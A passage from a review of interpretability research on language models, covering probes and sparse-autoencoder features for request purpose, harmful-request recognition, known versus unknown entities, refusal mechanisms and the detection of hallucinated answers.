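The study has one independent author and relies mostly on messages built from templates. Kwon got similar results with 23 freely written messages, but wrote them personally. The largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, also represented the purpose clearly and acknowledged the work without feedback 78% of the time. Another contrast, between wanting support and wanting a solution, was readable with 0.71 to 0.86 accuracy, but steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. So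 there is broader evidence that models represent a sender's purpose than that this representation controls their replies.

### What the request would take

To convert the menu, a model needs an exchange rate from outside, some arithmetic and a way to send email. *Structured but Silent*, the study of what capabilities a query requires, uses three yes-or-no distinctions of this kind:

| Distinction | One side | Other side |
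|---|---|---|
| Source | The model knows the information or the query supplies it | The model must fetch it |
| Transformation | The model only has to look something up | It must calculate, compare or combine |
| Effect on the world | The request only asks for information | It changes something, such as a booking |

Together they give eight classes. The menu request falls on the right-hand side of all three, and "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?" falls on the left-hand side.

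The probes predict these labels before the model has written anything. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B and three other models of similar size beat classifiers that used only the text, but they did much worse on deceptively worded queries. One such query asks for the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock". The title suggests a live inventory, but the query already gives the number.

When the researchers asked the four models to classify the ordinary queries, the models got all three labels right only 54 to 69% of the time, compared with 92.5 to 94.8% for the probes. The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on 1,600 labelled examples, while each model was given four. Some labels also follow unusual rules, such as counting "Find a hotel" as only asking for information even if the user obviously means to book one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was large on the source of information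 (97% against 79%) but very small on whether a request changes anything (99% against 98%).

The experiment included no interventions and did not let the models use tools. It therefore shows that the requirements can be decoded, but not that they affect whether a model searches, calculates or acts.

### Recognising a harmful request

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but it declines to write one for cleaning with both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. Neither substance makes the request harmful by itself, so the model has to connect the two. (It may also decline a question because it doesn't know the answer, which involves different features.)

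Lindsey and colleagues looked for the features that recognise harm by examining connections in their substitute network that hold across prompts. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, were mostly active on text like that used in pretraining. These fed into more general features that responded to many kinds of harmful request, typically when a person made one in a conversation with the model.

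The researchers suggest that basic training teaches the model about separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects them to the general features. They found very few refusal features when they built a feature dictionary from basic-training text alone, which supports this idea indirectly. Comparing the connections before and after fine-tuning would be a more direct test.

Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen general features had a consistent influence. They fell loosely into groups with different meanings, so they don't act as a single switch for harm.

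A model can also recognise a dangerous subject without recognising that a request is harmful. In a direct request for bomb-making instructions, features for "bomb" combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate the harmful-request features. In one case, the model had written the word "bomb" but had not connected it with the user's request for instructions. When the researchers strengthened a "make a bomb" feature at that word, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse immediately. Strengthening only the features for "bomb" raised the probability of refusal to just 6%.

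These features respond to what someone asks for, which may reveal little about why they are asking. A safety trainer and a poisoner could both ask what happens when bleach and ammonia mix, and if they use the same words, the model cannot tell them apart.

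## How does a model decide that it knows an entity well enough to answer?

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although Batkin is an invented name. Lindsey and colleagues had left out the markers that set up a conversation, so the model was only continuing a text, and a sentence like this normally ends with a sport. When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. It answered "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan.

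Fine-tuning evidently taught the model to decline some questions. To do so selectively, the model needs some internal signal of which names it can recall facts about.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a sign that a model knows an entity in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete statements about them, such as one naming a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the entities in between.

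They then used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active at the last token of each name. For feature $j$ and entity type $t$, they calculated

$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t},$$

where $f$ is the share of entities on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 80% of known films and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75 for films. To find a feature that works for all four types, they took each feature's lowest score across the types and chose the feature for which this was highest. A feature that responds only to films would fail this test. They chose the unknown-entity feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

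In the 2-billion-parameter model, the known-entity feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity feature is active on "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9 of 26, which makes sense if the model first has to put the name together. The features also responded as expected to 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Llama 3.1 8B has similar features.

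Steering with these features changed whether the model answered. When the researchers added the unknown-entity direction to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it made the model invent facts about a player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder also extracted directions linked to invented facts about unknown entities and changed a model's behaviour by steering along them.

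The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, which had not been fine-tuned for conversation. Their features still affected refusals in the chat version, so fine-tuning probably taught the model to base refusals on a distinction it had already learned between known and unknown entities.

The features also affect the recall pathway, in which attention heads carry attributes from the name to the last position. Two of these heads in Gemma 2 2B attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and steering with the known-entity feature increased their attention. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model both more likely to decline and less able to retrieve an attribute.

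### Declining by default

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features that are active when the model says it lacks the information to answer. These "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in any conversation with a user, so declining seems to be the default. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, activate features for unfamiliar names, which further activate the "can't answer" features.

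Jordan's name activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Batkin's name doesn't activate them, so the "can't answer" features stay active by default. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features for Jordan, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

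In a third case, the model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the experiment.

| Name in the question | "Can't answer" features | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Weak or inactive | "Basketball" |
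| Michael Batkin | Active | Declines |
| Josh Batson | Active | Declines |
| Andrej Karpathy | Suppressed by known-entity features | Names a paper by other people |

Several features that were active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper.

### Familiarity as a proxy for knowledge

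Suppose, using invented numbers, that the "can't answer" features start at 10 for every question and the model declines if they stay above 5. Jordan's name subtracts 9, Karpathy's subtracts 6 and Batkin's subtracts nothing, so the model answers the questions about Jordan and Karpathy and declines the one about Batkin. It answers the question about Karpathy even if it can't recall one of his papers, because recall doesn't affect the total.

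This proxy works much of the time, because a name that appears often in training text usually appears with facts about the person. It fails when the model has learned some facts about a person but not the one the user wants. The model also has to begin its answer with either "I apologize" or "One notable paper" several tokens before it has to produce a title. After "One notable paper", the title of a famous paper from Karpathy's field is a likely continuation.

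The features in Gemma have the same limitation because of how the researchers chose them. A film counted as known if the model could name its director and release year, even if it got the cast wrong. A feature selected to match that label applies to the film as a whole, so it can't show which facts about the film the model has.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, measured how far familiarity and correct answers can diverge, using 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. Linear probes read the hidden state at the end of a question such as "Who is X?", before the model had written anything. For Qwen3-14B, the probe separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.86. Yet even for the tenth of real entities with the most Wikipedia views, only 16% of the model's answers were correct. (A classifier that saw only the spelling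 of the names reached 0.79, so a good part of the probe's success may come from how real names look.)

In Bielik-11B, a model developed for Polish, familiarity was a better guide to whether an answer would be right. The probe's score rose with the number of page views, and the share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least viewed tenth to 68% in the most viewed. Familiarity still helped to predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views, but detecting a false answer about a familiar entity takes other signals.

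### Do the features cause refusals in normal use?

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, although the proposed circuit suggests that it might. The interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

The same doubt applies to Gemma. Ferrando and colleagues steered with directions about twice as long as the hidden state. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated this on 400 questions about unknown entities and found a similarly strong effect: refusals rose from 33% to 79%. They then changed the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting it to the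 value that the published steering produces, which is higher than any they had seen in the unedited model, raised refusals by 12 points.

A more direct test copies natural values between prompts. Gemma declined questions about 148 unknown entities 27.7 points more often than questions about 148 matched known ones. Che and Li copied a feature's value from the unknown prompt into the known one and calculated

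$$\text{share reproduced} = \frac{\text{rise in refusals after copying}}{\text{natural difference in refusals}}.$$

They also copied in the opposite direction and measured how much of the difference disappeared. They ran both tests on the two published features, and on the direction between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities:

| What they copied | Difference reproduced | Difference removed |
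|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

No single feature had an effect clearly different from zero. The broader directions did better, so the model seems to spread information about familiarity over more than one feature. In Llama, the direction's value was nearly enough to produce refusals, but the model declined almost as often without it, so the model probably has other ways of reaching the same decision.

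Another experiment compared questions that used different names for the same entity, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. Across 500 pairs of a common name and a rare one, using the common name raised Gemma's accuracy by an average of 11.2 points. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain (10.6 points), but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The hidden state at the name's token therefore contains information that helps the model answer, but the published feature doesn't carry it.

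However, an edit at one token may be too strict a test of whether the model uses a feature. Che and Li also tested a direction already known to control the refusal of instructions. Removing it at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues changed the weights to block the unknown-entity direction everywhere, and refusals fell sharply. The unknown-entity feature may well contribute to refusals in normal use, but the steering results greatly exaggerate its effect at the values it normally takes.

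### The Qwen replication

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason. The best sparse-autoencoder feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, and the signal was strongest in the middle layers, as in Gemma. A linear probe reached 0.887, and the direction between the average hidden states reached 0.859.

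The test was too small to establish that the probe is better, because the margins of error overlap (0.731 to 0.898 for the feature and 0.823 to 0.941 for the probe). It does show that the autoencoder brought no gain in accuracy. The autoencoder's advantage is that researchers can see what else activates a feature and may notice that it responds to something other than familiarity. For someone who only wants to flag unfamiliar names, a probe is simpler because it doesn't require training a second network first.

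Vicentino then tried to improve the model's calibration, so that it would answer when it had an answer and decline when it didn't. Steering with the single best feature had no effect. Switching off 200 features, 0.3% of the autoencoder's dictionary, had a much larger effect than switching off 200 random ones, but it made the model hallucinate more. This became clear only when another model checked the answers. Wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

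Only 8% of answers were correct to begin with, so the test could show little loss of knowledge, and "known" evidently did not mean that the model could answer these questions. The increase in wrong answers is still a useful warning. A change in the refusal rate can't show whether calibration improved, because it is easy to make a model decline more or less often without improving its judgement about when to decline.

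### Detecting without controlling

A direction that distinguishes unfamiliar entities from familiar ones may not be useful for making the model decline to answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly. But steering along the direction between their average hidden states made the model decline less often. Strengthening a sparse-autoencoder feature by up to 50 times did not change refusals, even though the feature was active for 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones.

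The researchers could sort 83% of the entities correctly from the length of the name's input embedding, before any layer had processed it, so the detection was easier than it sounds. Names like "Norlandia" look invented, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence that the model was checking its knowledge.

A direction for detecting fakes can be built from the words that typically open cautious and confident answers, and a direction for refusing can be built similarly. In four models, the cosine of the angle between the two ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. One of these models, Llama 3.2 1B, still declined all the questions about fakes, so the angle doesn't predict what a model will do.

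Mixing some of the refusal direction into the detection direction worked better. On a harder set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". Only one of 55 questions about real things went wrong. The mixed direction is a more promising control than the single features, but the test was small, and the researchers had to tune the steering strength for each model.

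Brzezinka suggests using the probe's score outside the model, without changing the model's behaviour. If a name appears unfamiliar, software can send the question to a document search before the model writes anything. The probe was the best or joint best of three methods that can be used before the model answers, in three of the four models compared. Methods that examine the model's answer were better at predicting errors on average.

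### Other languages

How familiar a model is with an entity depends on the text it was trained on. Brzezinka compared two models before and after further training on Polish text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the probe's score and a Polish entity's page views rose from 0.19 to 0.36. In Mistral-NeMo, it rose from 0.10 to 0.28. Model size made much less difference. The correlation was 0.08 in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.11 in one with 14 billion.

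The language of the question mattered little. When Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English ones about the same entities, or the reverse, the probes kept 96 to 101% of their AUROC. On entities absent from the training data, probes for the Bielik models kept at least 98%, but those for Gemma-4 kept only 74 to 93%. The names were the same in both languages, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model recognises a name written in another script.

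Brzezinka could also steer refusals when the questions were in Polish. Gemma-4-12B declined 24% of questions about well-known athletes, and moving its hidden states towards "unfamiliar" raised this to 100%. Moving them towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. Moving them equally far in random directions only produced garbled text. As in the earlier steering experiments, the interventions were strong, and Brzezinka tested them on the same athletes used to find the direction.

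### Do other models decline by default?

Gemma-4-12B was the only model in the Polish comparison that ever declined to answer. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models gave 1,600 answers each without refusing, though probes could detect familiarity in all of them. Gemma's refusals depended on more than familiarity. It declined 52 to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. Its training may have made it especially cautious about biographies.

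The order of events also seems to differ from the one in Claude. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had answers and questions that did not. They compared the scores of possible first tokens,

$$\Delta = \max_{t \in C} z_t - \max_{t \in A} z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, $A$ contains tokens that begin phrases such as "I don't know", and $C$ contains all the others. If $\Delta$ is positive, the model is about to answer. This was the case for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

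Nguyen and colleagues then split $\Delta$ into contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward parts. The running total favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the network, even when the model went on to decline. The shift towards declining came after that and was often too weak to prevent an answer. By this measure, these models start out answering and sometimes switch to declining, whereas Claude starts out declining and switches to answering when it recognises a known entity.

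The two accounts may be compatible, because "can't answer" features could be active for many layers before they affect the scores of output tokens. The questions also differed. Many of the unanswerable ones had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked it, so the problem was not an unfamiliar name. The account of two opposing forces doesn't fully fit the open models either. Removing the parts that Nguyen and colleagues had labelled as promoting answers made the models answer more of the questions that looked unanswerable, when it should have made them decline more. Those parts apparently help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

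Whatever the mechanism, declining is unreliable in many recent models. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested 23 models on non-existent terms and entities made from pieces of real ones, such as "Battle for Wagner". The table shows how often some of the models failed to decline or to express doubt about an invented entity, depending on the question:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it refer to? | Where was it? |
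|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (reasoning) | 15% | 67% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (reasoning, low effort) | 5% | 62% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (reasoning, medium effort) | 4% | 58% | 68% |

Most of these models could identify the entity as nonexistent when asked directly, but they often answered as though it existed when the question presupposed that it did. A sense of familiarity that affects the direct answer evidently doesn't always prevent the mistaken one. The invented names may also seem familiar because their parts are, much as Karpathy's name was familiar even though the paper was not. Jung and Gonen measured only behaviour, so their results can't separate these explanations. Reasoning did not solve the problem, although GPT-OSS made fewer errors when it reasoned more. Llama's figures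 were low, but it also declined relatively often when asked about things that exist.

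## Can internal signals separate true answers from false ones?

An error detector needs a signal that differs between true and false answers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper that other people wrote, a familiarity signal could not have been used to detect the error, because it stays the same whichever paper the model names.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad and colleagues reported that probes could predict from a model's internal states whether its answer was right. Most of the useful information was at the tokens of the answer itself, such as a name inside a longer sentence. Sometimes a probe favoured the right answer while the model wrote a wrong one. The probes also worked on similar tasks but failed on very different ones, so Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several separate notions of truth.

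### Knowledge that doesn't reach the output

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea that models know more than they write into something researchers can measure. They take a question $q$, a set of correct answers $a$ and a set of plausible wrong answers $a'$. Any method that gives each answer a score $S$ will put some of the correct answers above some of the wrong ones. They define knowledge as the share of pairs that the method puts in the right order:

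$$K(q) = \frac{\#\{(a, a') : S(q, a) > S(q, a')\}}{\#\{(a, a')\}}.$$

An external score uses only output token probabilities, while an internal score can also use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external score.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how three methods scored six candidate answers for Gemma-2-9B:

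| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

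The model would usually answer "BMW", but the probe put both correct answers first.

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model grade them. They kept the entities in the test questions out of the probe's training data, so the probe could not have learned these facts in training. The probe's average $K$ exceeded that of the best external score by 57% in Gemma, 48% in Mistral-7B and 14% in Llama-3-8B, an average of 40%. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%.

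For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never wrote the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the researchers trained it on labelled answers, whereas the external scores were raw probabilities. A classifier trained on several output signals might have closed part of the gap. It might even have recovered some of the answers that the model never generated. One such answer was "Volvo Buses", which Gemma still rated highly when prompted to check it.

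*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar result for numbers. A linear model trained on hidden states often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The linear model needed only a few dozen labelled examples. Even these could give it an unfair advantage by teaching it what range of values to expect, but that can't be the whole explanation, because linear models trained on other statistics also beat the written answers without any examples of the statistic in question.

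### Flagging invented names in long answers

Much of the early evidence for truth signals came from synthetic datasets. Servedio and colleagues (2025) challenged it for this reason, since the results may not carry over to text that a model writes itself, and built a more realistic dataset. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained their probes mainly on long answers written by language models. They built the training data as follows:

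1. They asked five models for detailed answers about specialist topics, famous people, publications and court cases.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, marked the names, dates, citations and other entities in each answer and looked for evidence that they were right.
3. It labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.
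4. Every token took the label of the entity it belonged to.

The probe reads the hidden state $h_i$ at each token, 95% of the way through the network, and calculates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity:

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

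The researchers began by training the probe token by token, then gradually shifted the emphasis to the highest-scoring token in each entity, because an error may lie in only part of an entity. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, and a probe trained to flag every token equally would also learn to flag "born".

A stronger version of the probe uses LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights to the model's earlier layers. Because this training changes the model to make hallucinations easier to detect, the linear probe's results are better evidence of what the original hidden states contain.

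The table compares AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The baselines are the uncertainty of the next-token probabilities, the improbability of the model's own tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

| Test | Best of the three baselines | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
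| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data included no medical answers from HealthBench and no mathematics, so the probes detect more than the kinds of invention they were trained on. Their advantage is less consistent on short answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, next-token uncertainty scored 0.94, slightly better than the linear probe's 0.92. In a long answer, a model may be uncertain about wording as well as facts, which probably makes the baselines less useful there.

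Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones did. The gap was less than 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones.

The labels contain a fair number of errors. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, Claude caught 81% of them but also wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

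Many false statements, such as "Barack Obama was born in Chicago," contain only real entities, so a focus on entities can miss them. Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues did not design the probes to detect these errors.

### When a false answer comes from real knowledge

Training text often mentions Barack Obama and Chicago together. A model can use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago". The same association can produce "Chicago" after "Barack Obama was born in the city of", where the right answer is Honolulu. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use this example to argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, and reveal much less about whether the result is true. (They count "studied in Chicago" as correct, though Obama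 taught law there and studied elsewhere. The argument works equally well with "taught".)

In both sentences, the model can recall "Chicago" from Obama's name in the usual way. It gives the false answer because it puts too little weight on "born". An observer who saw only a strong flow of information from Obama's name to the answer would have no reason to suspect an error.

Cheang and colleagues contrast this with "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model might complete with "Portland". If the model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, it can only produce a plausible city. They call such a completion an unassociated hallucination, and the false statement about Obama an associated hallucination.

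They sorted wrong answers into these two groups with a blocking test. They recorded the probabilities $P$ that the model gave to possible next tokens, then blocked attention to the subject's name and recorded the new probabilities $Q$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two sets are:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)},$$

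where $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. The result is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two sets have no possible answer in common.

In an invented example, blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 90% to 10%, which gives a divergence of 0.53 if we treat all other answers as one. Blocking Brenda Johnston's name lowers the probability of "Portland" from 30% to 20%, which gives a divergence of only 0.01. The researchers classed a wrong answer as associated if its divergence was higher than the average for correct answers.

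The test questions asked for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. LLaMA-3-8B got 3,506 of the 12,293 questions right. Of its wrong answers, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. The researchers then measured how well several signals separated each group from the correct answers:

| Signal | AUROC, unassociated | AUROC, associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
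| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every signal detected unassociated hallucinations well. On associated ones, the probes did only somewhat better than chance, and the other two signals did no better than chance. Checking whether the model gives the same answer several times also worked less well on associated hallucinations, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84 on unassociated ones.

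Hidden states at the last token suggest why. When the model has little information about the subject, these states mostly reflect the question's template, so they are similar across questions and form a recognisable cluster. Correct answers and associated hallucinations both draw on details of the individual subject, so their hidden states spread out over the same region.

The researchers also tried to train the model to decline questions, using 1,000 unassociated hallucinations paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers to keep. It then declined 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind, but only 28% of the associated kind. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it evidently treated associated hallucinations much like correct answers. When trained on associated hallucinations, the model declined only 33% of new examples of the same kind.

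This result follows partly from the blocking test, which selects the wrong answers that depend most on the subject's name. These answers therefore resemble correct ones in at least one respect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also altered the hidden states at the subject and at the last token, which they had not used to sort the answers. Those changes also had similar effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations. The cut-off is the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it, so the unassociated group may well include errors that draw on real associations.

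Associated hallucinations are most common for well-known people. For subjects in the highest of three bands of Wikipedia views, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated ones. In the lowest band, 1% were associated and 94% were unassociated. So unassociated hallucinations, which are easier to detect, were more common even for famous people. But a model that declines questions about unfamiliar names would avoid many unassociated hallucinations, and associated ones would then make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

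These findings are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues because the probes made different comparisons. Cheang and colleagues' probes compared answers to different questions, using the model's state as it produced each one, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' probe compared several answers to the same question after the model had read each of them. A model could produce "Chicago" through ordinary recall, and a probe could still rank "Honolulu" higher based on the model's hidden states after reading each answer.

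### What hidden states add to simpler signals

Answer probability and subject popularity detected unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes did. A probe's high AUROC therefore doesn't show how much information the hidden states add beyond these two measures. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training.

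Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured the added value directly. They trained a classifier on everything available without hidden states, including the text of the question and answer, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. Then they added a probe's score and calculated

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{output signals} + \text{hidden states}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{output signals}).$$

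One task was to recall the identifier of a known type of cyberattack or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The other was a set of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

| Model and task | Output signals | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
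| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The gains for identifiers are tiny, but the task left little room for improvement. The same invented identifier could appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could memorise which ones were fake. Few detectors in practice would have that advantage. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The multiple-choice results are more informative. Hidden states helped noticeably there, although Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also used the explanation the model wrote with its choice.

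The question itself can also indicate how likely an error is. Many test sets mix easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ended, so a probe can do well by detecting the year. To prevent this, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) added obscure questions about older events, such as who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. It then compared each probe with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length, subject area and expected difficulty.

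For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was at most about 3 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers at predicting whether an answer would be correct, which is within the margin of error. Its advantage was clearer, at 7.4 points, when predicting whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer. This makes sense because the model itself determines whether it declines, so its hidden states must contain that information by the time it begins to write. They need not contain information about whether an answer is true, since that depends on the world.

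Llama 3.2 3B gave very different results. On two sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, its probe beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points. On PopQA, the advantage was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B. Llama's size is between theirs, so size doesn't explain the difference. Llama's probes also kept most of their accuracy when Kazei trained them on one dataset and tested them on another. Kazei suggests that training is responsible, because Meta taught its Llama 3 models to decline questions they had been answering confidently but wrongly. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar.

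However, the classifiers in this comparison did not use the model's output probabilities. Given Carmichael's result, much of Llama's advantage could come from confidence that is also visible in the output.

### Can another model spot the errors just as well?

If a model's hidden states contain private information about its errors, they should predict those errors better than another model's hidden states do. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Masked by Consensus* (2026). They trained two probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, one on that model's own hidden states and the other on the hidden states of a different model reading the same question.

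Over the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no reliable advantage. This may be because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions, they were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so signs that one model would fail also helped predict failure in the other.

The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. On factual questions, the model's own states now had a small advantage over the best outside model, at most 0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers. The advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and then grew, which fits with the model retrieving facts from its own weights. On mathematics questions, the model's own states had no consistent advantage at any depth.

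Selecting these questions handicaps the outside model, because any signs in its hidden states that it will succeed now lead to the wrong prediction. The size of the advantage is therefore hard to interpret. But the handicap can arise only if a model's hidden states contain information about its own success, so the result still suggests that some of this information is specific to each model.

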